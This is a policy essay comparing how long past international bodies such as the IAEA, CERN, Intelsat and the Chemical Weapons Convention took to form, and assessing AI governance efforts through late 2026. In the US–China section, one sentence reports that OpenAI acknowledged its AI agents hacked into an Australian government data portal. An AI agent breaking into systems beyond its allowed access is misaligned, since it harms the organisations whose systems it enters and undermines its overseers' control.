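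The remaining steps took about nine months. A conference of 81 countries approved the IAEA's statute on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the agency's *Statute* page. *Atoms for Peace*, a law review article, records that 70 states signed the statute three days after the vote. It took effect once 26 of them had ratified it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). By then, a preparatory commission was already organising the agency's first general conference.

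The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower proposed, could form quickly partly because it required little of its members. They had to pay a share of its budget, but they did not have to buy or sell nuclear material through it, and they had to accept inspections only if they received its help. Members also expected to gain from joining, since many governments believed in the mid-1950s that nuclear power would soon make them rich.

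The tradeoff was that the agency couldn't do what Eisenhower had wanted. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind, and that by 1957 none of them looked likely to happen soon. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and Britain pledged 20, but bomb material never moved out of the arsenals as planned. Between 1952 and 1960, the American stockpile grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. An AI agency formed in four years might likewise be unable to do what its founders wanted.

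The founders also had not figured out how inspections would work. When Molotov objected that Eisenhower's plan would spread weapons material around the world, an American official had to tell John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets later asked how the United States would stop the spread, the Americans' best answer was that "ways could be found." Early estimates of how many inspectors a single plant would need were absurdly high. Governments agreed to the agency anyway, so the lack of a proven way to verify limits on AI need not stop them from starting talks, though it may well prevent a strict agreement.

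### The inspections came later

In 1959 the IAEA's safeguards division had five professionals, two secretaries and no inspectors, according to Grumm's *IAEA safeguards*. The agency's board had approved the first agreement to apply safeguards that January, for a small Japanese reactor, and only after long arguments. The Soviet Union compared safeguards to a spider's web for trapping developing countries. India was suspicious of controls on its young nuclear programme, and some Western European governments wanted to protect Euratom, their own regional system.

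The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted its first general safeguards rules in 1961, and they covered only fairly small reactors. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) describes the concessions the agency's board made to get them passed. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government could choose their arrival airport and route, and could send officials with them everywhere. The first inspection took place in 1962 at a research reactor in Norway, five years after the agency was founded.

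Extending inspections became much easier in 1963, when the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support them. Fischer suggests several reasons, including calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis and, above all, worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. Moscow had called the agency a trap, but it now looked like a way to watch an old enemy. By 1968 the agency had rules for almost every type of nuclear plant.

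These rules gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) a tested system to build on. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. Ireland had proposed UN action against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958, and negotiations on the treaty began in 1965. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The first comprehensive safeguards agreement followed in 1972, the IAEA says. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries did not ratify the treaty until 1975 or 1976. They did not want inspectors to learn their commercial secrets while the nuclear-weapon states, whose companies competed with theirs, did not have to accept inspections.

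The agency needed many more years to build up its staff.

| | 1970 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 172 | 2,050 |
| Inspectors | 40 | 190 |
| Safeguards spending | About $1 million | $38 million |

The agency got better at the work as it grew. Each inspector made about four inspections a year in 1970 and almost eleven in 1986. But the agency had access only to places that governments had declared, and in 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. The agency then reviewed its whole approach so that it could also look for undeclared activities. By 2022 it was responsible for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

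### When the clock starts

People who cite the IAEA can get very different answers about how long it took to form, even though the dates of its statute, the statute's entry into force and the agency's first inspection are undisputed.

| Clock starts with | Statute approved, October 1956 | In force, July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-nation declaration, November 1945 | 10 years 11 months | 11 years 8 months | 16 to 17 years |
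| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | 10 years 4 months | 11 years 1 month | About 16 years |
| Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 2 years 10 months | 3 years 7 months | 8 to 9 years |

In *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the French official Bertrand Goldschmidt (1977) counts from the idea of controlling nuclear energy, which came more than ten years before the agency. That count is right for measuring how long the world went without an institution after people recognised the danger. Counting from Eisenhower's 1953 speech is better for estimating how long a workable proposal takes to become a treaty, but nobody could have known then that his speech would succeed where Baruch's had failed.

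The same is true of AI. OpenAI's founders proposed an international inspecting body in May 2023, and 3 years and 7 months later, in December 2026, no such body existed. The IAEA's statute entered into force the same length of time after Eisenhower's speech. Historians will need to know what came of the 2023 proposal before they can decide whether to treat it as the Baruch Plan of AI or start counting from a proposal nobody has made yet.

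### Four other institutions

**CERN.** The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. The American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO to support the idea in 1950. Eleven countries created a provisional council in February 1952, which chose a site in Geneva and began planning the particle accelerators before a permanent organisation existed. The founding convention was ready to sign in July 1953 and took effect in September 1954.

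Physicists started the effort to create CERN, but only governments could pay for it. Few European countries could afford a large accelerator alone, which gave them a reason to join and sped up CERN's formation. It also helped that CERN avoided military work and did not require its members to stop any of their own research. A joint laboratory for AI safety could plausibly form as fast. An international project to build AGI would be harder to set up, because the United States can already build frontier AI alone.

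**Intelsat.** The United States started Intelsat, an organisation to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. In August 1962 Congress passed a law creating Comsat, a private company to represent the country in such a system. Two years later, in August 1964, the United States and a small group of mostly Western countries signed interim agreements, which took effect for them the same day. Intelsat's first satellite was in orbit by April 1965.

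The interim terms gave Comsat most of the votes and made it the manager. European governments disliked this, but they had no comparable satellites, and the agreements promised a later conference on permanent terms, which opened in 1969. The permanent agreements, which gave Comsat less power, were ready to sign in August 1971 and entered into force in February 1973. Counting from the American law, Intelsat took two years to begin and ten and a half to get permanent terms.

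Forethought modeled its international AGI project on Intelsat partly because a small group can agree faster. Its draft treaty is also interim, and the parties would make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the interim terms could decide everything important. Intelsat's members could renegotiate with Comsat because they had customers and ground stations that the system needed, but a country that had already built superintelligence might not need anything from its partners.

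Intelsat also shows that companies can have a formal place in an intergovernmental arrangement. Governments negotiated the framework, and Comsat signed the operating agreement under it alongside foreign telecommunications bodies, many of them state-run.

**The Montreal Protocol.** In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that did not require them to cut production. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Talks on binding cuts began in December 1986 and led to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol entered into force in January 1989.

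DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed controls for years. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits, and in March 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs. The science had become harder to dispute by then, and American companies expected Congress or a court to force new rules on them. An international limit would at least apply to their foreign competitors. DuPont could also hope to sell the substitutes, which cost more and would have had few buyers while CFCs were legal.

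DuPont's change of position made a strict agreement easier for the American government to support, although the company did not start the process. AI developers that ask for binding limits could help in the same way. But they have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, because a company that slows down has no other frontier model to sell in place of the one it didn't train.

States had discussed a ban on chemical weapons in Geneva since the late 1960s, and a working group on what became the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980. In 1984 the United States proposed a draft with inspections at very short notice. The Soviet Union objected to these intrusive inspections until 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted them in principle. The American government then began to doubt that inspectors should have unlimited access, because the chemical industry and the military had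 secrets to protect. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population made the ban more urgent, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the suspicion.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It needed 65 ratifications, and the US Senate approved it only days before it took effect. Inspections began within weeks because a preparatory commission had spent the previous four years writing procedures and training inspectors. The IAEA, by contrast, had started its safeguards work almost from nothing. Governments that want an AI inspectorate could do much of the same preparation before a treaty is in force.

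| | Clock starts with | Text ready to sign | In force | Start to force | First checks or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | Inspection, 1962 |
| NPT | Irish proposal, October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months | First comprehensive safeguards agreement, 1972 |
| CERN | De Broglie's proposal, December 1949 | July 1953 | September 1954 | 4 years 9 months | First accelerator, 1957 |
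| Intelsat, interim | American law, August 1962 | August 1964 | August 1964 | 2 years | First satellite, April 1965 |
| Intelsat, permanent | American law, August 1962 | August 1971 | February 1973 | 10 years 6 months | Already running |
| Montreal Protocol | Scientists' warning, June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14 years 7 months | Procedure for non-compliance, 1990 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years | Inspections, 1997 |

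The start dates in the table mark different kinds of events, and changing them changes the order. The Montreal Protocol took 2 years and 1 month if measured from the start of talks on binding cuts instead of from the scientific warning, which makes it one of the fastest. The IAEA took longer than Intelsat's permanent terms if measured from the Baruch Plan.

Still, the institutions that formed quickest mostly offered their members benefits, such as an accelerator, a satellite link or help with nuclear power. Agreements that required states to give up a weapon and admit inspectors took more than a decade. A limit on the pace of AI would be more like those agreements.

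No company started the process in any of these cases. Scientists were the first to ask for nuclear control, a European laboratory and protection of the ozone layer, and governments then decided whether to act. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were in much the same position as Franck's physicists, except that the physicists could not offer to change how a company worked.

### Small groups and large ones

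*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, uses past institutions to examine how quickly a central body for AI could form. Their examples suggest that negotiations take longer when more parties are involved. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut among 125 parties. The comparison exaggerates the effect of size, because the Uruguay Round also dealt with services and patents and created the World Trade Organization. But a group of 19 would probably have finished it sooner.

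Bringing an agreement into force may also take longer than negotiating it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Among the cases in the table, the delay between agreement and entry into force ranged from none for Intelsat's interim terms to more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators can shorten this delay by requiring less of the countries that join. The 2015 Paris climate agreement imposed few legal obligations, partly so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, but this also made the agreement weaker.

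Cihon, Maas and Kemp expect AI to be a hard case. Talks on new technologies tend to drag on when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when governments know much less than private industry or some governments know much less than others. Both conditions apply to AI. They also warn that powerful actors can establish their own practices while a formal body is still taking shape, and that later negotiators may have to accept those practices.

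Governments can move faster by leaving some countries out at first, or by splitting the subject into several smaller agreements. Two governments could agree on reporting accidents without waiting for a hundred others to agree on limits to training. Countries outside the small group can carry on as before, but this matters less for frontier AI than it did for tariffs, as long as the group includes both the United States and China.

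Acting quickly can also lock in mistakes. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016, 29 years after the protocol was signed. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation or clauses that make rules expire. An AI agreement would probably need both, since a limit that made sense for one generation of models could be pointless for the next.

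### The institutions that never formed

Lists of international institutions leave out those that never came into existence, such as Baruch's authority and the International Trade Organization. More than 50 countries signed the trade organisation's charter in Havana in 1948, but the US Congress never approved it, and the organisation never opened. The IAEA survived, but the fuel bank at the centre of Eisenhower's speech came to nothing.

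Any average of how long these institutions took to form is misleading, because it leaves out the proposals that failed. Suppose there were ten serious proposals, of which five became institutions after an average of five years and five led nowhere. Someone who looked only at the institutions would conclude that a proposal takes five years, but an eleventh proposal would have only an even chance of ever becoming an institution. Nobody can calculate the real odds from the cases in the table, because there is no complete list of the failures.

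The lists also omit quick, modest arrangements that people don't usually think of as institutions. After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline. It was working by the end of August, ten months after the crisis, which supports the argument that governments act fastest after a scare. It also required neither side to give up anything. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles the hotline more than the IAEA.

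In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. It failed to win the G7's approval in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. A looser body, the Global Partnership on AI, began work in June 2020 with 15 members. If the partnership counts as the same institution as the proposed panel, it took about a year and a half to form; otherwise, the proposal failed.

### Working before the treaty does

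Governments can cooperate before they have a permanent treaty. CERN's provisional council chose the laboratory's site and hired physicists, and Intelsat launched satellites under interim terms for more than eight years. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was meant to be part of an International Trade Organization. When that organisation failed, the agreement continued to apply provisionally until 1995.

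Inspections can start this way too. By the end of 1959 the United States had agreements to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology with 42 countries, which had to accept safeguards as buyers. Americans did the checks at first, but from the 1960s the United States transferred much of this work to the IAEA. Other exporting countries followed its example. An exporter of AI chips could require buyers to accept inspectors now and hand the job to an international body later. Only a government or company with something others badly want could demand this, and China is trying to avoid depending on American chips.

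Interim arrangements can also take work away from the institution they are supposed to prepare for. Fischer explains that many members of Congress preferred to supply nuclear material directly to countries they trusted, because this let them decide who received it. That is one reason the IAEA never became an important channel for nuclear fuel. If the United States offered AI models and chips to its allies through separate deals, those allies might have less reason to build an international institution.

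Leicht's preferred precedent, the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, also began with an interim deal. In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme in return for limited relief from sanctions, and the final agreement followed 20 months later. Leicht thinks it worked much better than many other attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because it dealt with one risk from one country. However, it didn't last, and the powers that negotiated it were restricting another country's technology, whereas an AI agreement would require the United States and China to restrict their own.

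### Against the pace of AI

Even two years may be too long for AI. In a November 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If it kept to that speed for 3 years and 7 months, the time between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA's entry into force, it would make as much progress as in more than seven years at its earlier pace.

If the speed doubled again every year, the gap would be much larger. The first year would bring two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, the second four, the third eight and the last seven months a little over nine, for a total of about 23 years. The two years Intelsat took would bring six years' worth. The same calculation for the 11 years and 1 month after the Baruch Plan gives more than 4,000 years, which suggests that the trend should not be extended that far.

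METR's figure covers only one company. It also measures how fast AI is developing, but a treaty is too late only if AI becomes dangerous, or one side wins outright, before the treaty takes effect. Nobody knows how many doublings away that is. A limit on a particular capability might be out of date before the treaty entered into force, but a right for inspectors to enter data centres could still be useful several generations of models later.

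The speed of diplomacy also varies. The Soviet Union spent 16 months rejecting or ignoring American outlines for the IAEA, but once it joined the drafting group, the twelve countries finished the statute in eight weeks. They had a draft to work from and did not have to settle the hardest questions about inspection. If Washington and Beijing decided they wanted an agreement on AI, past intervals would be little help in predicting how long they would need to write it. Those intervals would be more useful for estimating how long it might take to build a staff that could check compliance, and that work can begin before the two governments agree.

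## What governments have started on AI since 2023

Governments issued their first joint statement on the risks of AI in November 2023, five months after Britain announced a summit on the subject. That was fast even compared with Intelsat, but the statement did not require its signatories to do anything. Since then governments have held three more summits, linked their testing institutes, written a treaty and opened talks between Washington and Beijing. So far only the European Union has imposed binding rules on frontier developers that apply in more than one country.

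### Four summits

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They recognised that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic" harm and promised to cooperate in studying it. The host, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, had not asked for much more. He wrote that week in *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it* that countries needed a shared understanding of the risks before they could work together on them.

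He also wrote that many of the loudest warnings came from the people building the technology, and the dates support this. OpenAI's founders proposed an international inspection body in May 2023. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that same month and announced the summit in June.

The Bletchley summit had two practical results. Governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and several developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. China did not join the testing arrangement.

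Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, defining what level of risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper, this commits companies from both the United States and China to a conditional pause.

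The companies only partly kept these promises. By March 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published frameworks, and xAI's was a draft. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve, although 17 Chinese companies had signed separate safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance in December 2024. Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing safety information. Google said it had honoured them. The dispute ended there because the Seoul commitments gave nobody the job of ruling on it.

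At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the Paris summit, but that summit adopted none. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance warned at the summit against paralysing the technology with regulation, according to The Next Web's *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

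India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, roughly three times as many as at Bletchley. But the declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and catastrophic risk had moved down the agenda since Bletchley. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported in December 2025 that critics faulted Britain for doing little about international cooperation or binding controls after its own summit. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

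### Institutes that test by permission

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 their institutes met in San Francisco as a network with those of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission. The institutes had begun testing the same model separately to see whether they got the same results. This work is necessary because governments that measure a model differently are unlikely to agree on whether it has crossed a limit.

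The institutes have since moved away from the word "safety". Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that December the network, which China has never joined, took a longer name that refers to measurement and evaluation. According to AP, the American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The changes are partly cosmetic, since Britain's institute still studies loss of control over AI.

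Developers let the British institute test their models voluntarily, but Washington has also sought a say in when they do. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The administration had already stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

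Washington reversed its request within weeks. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced on 12 October that the institute would again see models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international safety work, and notes that Trump's new AI task force had just told developers to report security incidents.

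American companies were already cooperating with a foreign government on safety when their own government told them to stop. This counts against the view that governments must lead because companies won't.

### Treaties, a European law and a UN panel

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. In September 2019 it set up a committee to study the idea, and in May 2024 it adopted the text. The treaty opened for signature that September, and Britain, the EU and the United States under President Biden were among the first to sign. It requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

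The treaty takes effect three months after five parties ratify it, including at least three members of the Council. It was not in force by the end of 2025. Even once in force, it will do little for frontier safety. It doesn't limit what a company may train, and governments can exempt national security and choose how to apply the principles to private companies. They check compliance mainly by reporting to one another.

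The EU's AI Act regulates frontier developers more directly. Since August 2025 it has required companies that sell the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue. The Act binds American companies without the US government's consent, but only if they sell in the EU's 27 countries, and it doesn't set a pace for AI development. The first duties on frontier models took effect four years and four months after the Commission proposed the Act.

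The United Nations has created two bodies for discussion and advice. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence once a year and may not prescribe policy. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. These are the only standing AI bodies open to every country, which suits the many states that had joined no earlier initiative, but neither has power over developers.

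| Step | Convener | Members | Binding | Checking | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | No | None | 5 months from announcement |
| Seoul commitments | Britain and South Korea | 16 companies, later 20 | No | Companies publish their own frameworks | 6 months from Bletchley |
| Network of institutes | United States, for the first meeting | 9 countries and the European Commission | No | Tests, if developers allow them | 6 months from statement of intent |
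| Paris statement | France and India | About 60 countries | No | None | 9 months from Seoul |
| New Delhi declaration | India | More than 80 countries | No | None | 12 months from Paris |
| Council of Europe convention | Council of Europe | Open to other states | Once in force | Reports between governments | 4 years 8 months to a text |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 27 countries | Yes | The Commission can evaluate models | 4 years 4 months to first frontier duties |
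| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | 40 experts | No | None | 17 months from Compact to appointments |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Two countries | No | None | 4 months from first summit to agreement |

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had tried talking about AI before Trump returned to office. In November 2023 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks, and officials met once, in Geneva, in May 2024. In November 2024 the two leaders said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

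Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That insight could make the talks worthwhile even for a government that doesn't want to slow AI development.

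Negotiators met again on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). By 26 September the two governments had announced both this alert channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

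Those details matter because a government could mistake a foreign AI agent's accidental break-in for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such a break-in was an accident. By then, OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal.

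On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent described a slightly larger agenda, in which he expected China and the United States to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If officials in both countries tested models in similar ways, they would have the beginnings of a common measure, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack.

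The channel was still not working a few days later. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials. The article mainly covers a new promise by the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, to protect their AI supply chains and stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. On 16 November the Commerce Department also tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

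Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that neither side announced a major breakthrough, but that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

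Bessent said the next day the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, The Straits Times reports. This was the most definite result, and it goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" and "involved" are open to interpretation, and neither country can check the other's command systems. The agreement also doesn't affect what companies train.

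Much of this depends on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge. But Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said in effect that Trump was less able to deliver on his promises since losing Congress, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### Why neither government will slow down

Trump's reason is that the United States is ahead. In September he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also thinks the danger is overstated and has called concerns about AI a "hoax". Bessent argues that the United States should keep its lead because people are already using Chinese models in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports.

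The administration's objection to international institutions is separate. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A serious argument for this position is that a body set up today to exchange test results could acquire members and powers that its founders did not want, and a country that leads in AI has more to lose from that. Its weakness is that it treats every future institution as harmful and leaves out the harm from an accident that only an institution could have prevented.

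The Chinese government supports talks and new institutions but is hostile to American plans to slow AI development. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. But Chinese state newspapers saw Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back, and they had reason to, since he wants to widen the American lead. The foreign ministry made a related complaint about the supply-chain declaration, according to VOA, saying it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

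Each government's objection applies to a different kind of limit. As a made-up example, if each country advances one unit a month and the United States is 12 units ahead, China will reach today's American level in 12 months. If both halve their speed, China will need 24 months, so a speed limit prolongs the American lead, as the Chinese newspapers suspect. If both instead keep their speed but agree on a ceiling three units above today's American level, the United States will reach it in three months and China in 15. A fixed ceiling therefore ends the American lead, so Trump's reasoning rules it out.

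A ceiling that rises slowly would fall somewhere between the two, so both may be able to accept it. But Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

Trump has not been entirely consistent. On 20 November he said the United States and China could work together on safeguards, and in the same remarks repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That would explain why it has agreed to an incident channel and nothing more demanding.

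### An agency, a compact and two G20 summits

Norway and Finland, which launched September's call for an international AI institution, differ on where to put it. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that relays Politico, says Finland's Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the plan merely because the UN would run it. Norway's Støre looks to the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency, because smaller groups are more focused.

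The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call, but Hindustan Times notes that France, Britain, China and the United States did not sign it. Those four countries have most of the world's frontier developers. The 22 leaders who signed can propose an agency, but very little of what it would inspect is in their countries.

Andy Burnham put forward his own plan at the UN the same week. He wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that draws up a single set of global principles and standards, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). On 30 November he added that humans should be able to step in when an AI system goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

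The Straits Times reports that Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work for much more capable systems. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* says the institute is due to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The leaders would agree on the compact itself in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, though Burnham admits the world can't wait that long.

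The G20 summit in Miami takes place on 14 and 15 December 2026 at a golf resort that Trump's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump says Xi will come, and the two expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. As host, the United States has cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks. AI is one of the summit's three main subjects, but it falls under innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026).

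The United States has asked the other G20 members not to create any new institution to govern AI. The Next Web calls this a procedural demand, because the United States is opposing any new body that could write rules rather than proposing rules it prefers. It invited OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to the first preparatory meeting, in September. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 decides by consensus, so a single member can keep a new institution out of the final text at this year's summit in Miami and next year's in Manchester.

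The British standards could be useful even if Washington objects. Developers can run the institute's tests without a G20 communiqué, and Hassabis has already endorsed Burnham's plan. If American and Chinese companies both adopted the tests, Britain would have started international coordination without the American or Chinese government. But Washington could tell American companies to stop, as it did in September.

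### Who asked first

Governments have been better than developers at bringing countries and companies together on AI. They got American and Chinese officials to agree to the same declaration in 2023, and American and Chinese companies to agree to the same commitments in 2024. No company has done either. Governments have also made many proposals, but only the EU has bound frontier developers across borders or can fine them. Governments have done even less on verification. Several institutes test models with the developers' permission, and the European Commission can evaluate models on sale in the EU, but no government checks what another country's companies do inside their laboratories.

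Developers had usually asked for something before governments acted on frontier safety.

| Government step | What developers had done by then |
|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, announced June 2023 | OpenAI's founders had proposed an international inspecting body |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks |
| Council of Europe convention, begun 2019 | No comparable request |
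| UN panel and Dialogue, agreed 2024 | OpenAI's founders had asked for a stronger body |
| New US–China talks, agreed May 2026 | No joint appeal yet; the employees' statement came in July |
| Norwegian and Finnish call, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace that month |
| Burnham's compact, September to November 2026 | The same appeals, and calls with Amodei and Hassabis |

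The fact that the requests came first doesn't prove that they caused the governments' steps, but there is better evidence in two cases. Sunak cited the developers' warnings in 2023, and the Norwegian and Finnish text, on the Finnish president's website, mentions executives who fear that AI could outpace efforts to manage its risks. Governments have also acted without such prompting for their own reasons, such as human rights in the Council of Europe and the fear of misreading a rival in the US–China talks.

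Governments nearly always responded with something weaker than developers had requested. OpenAI's founders asked for inspections and got a declaration, and three years later Amodei asked for a law and got a voluntary accord. The main exception is the Seoul commitments, in which governments got 17 companies to promise to adopt a practice that three others had already begun. This took six months and no treaty, but governments had no way to enforce the promises.
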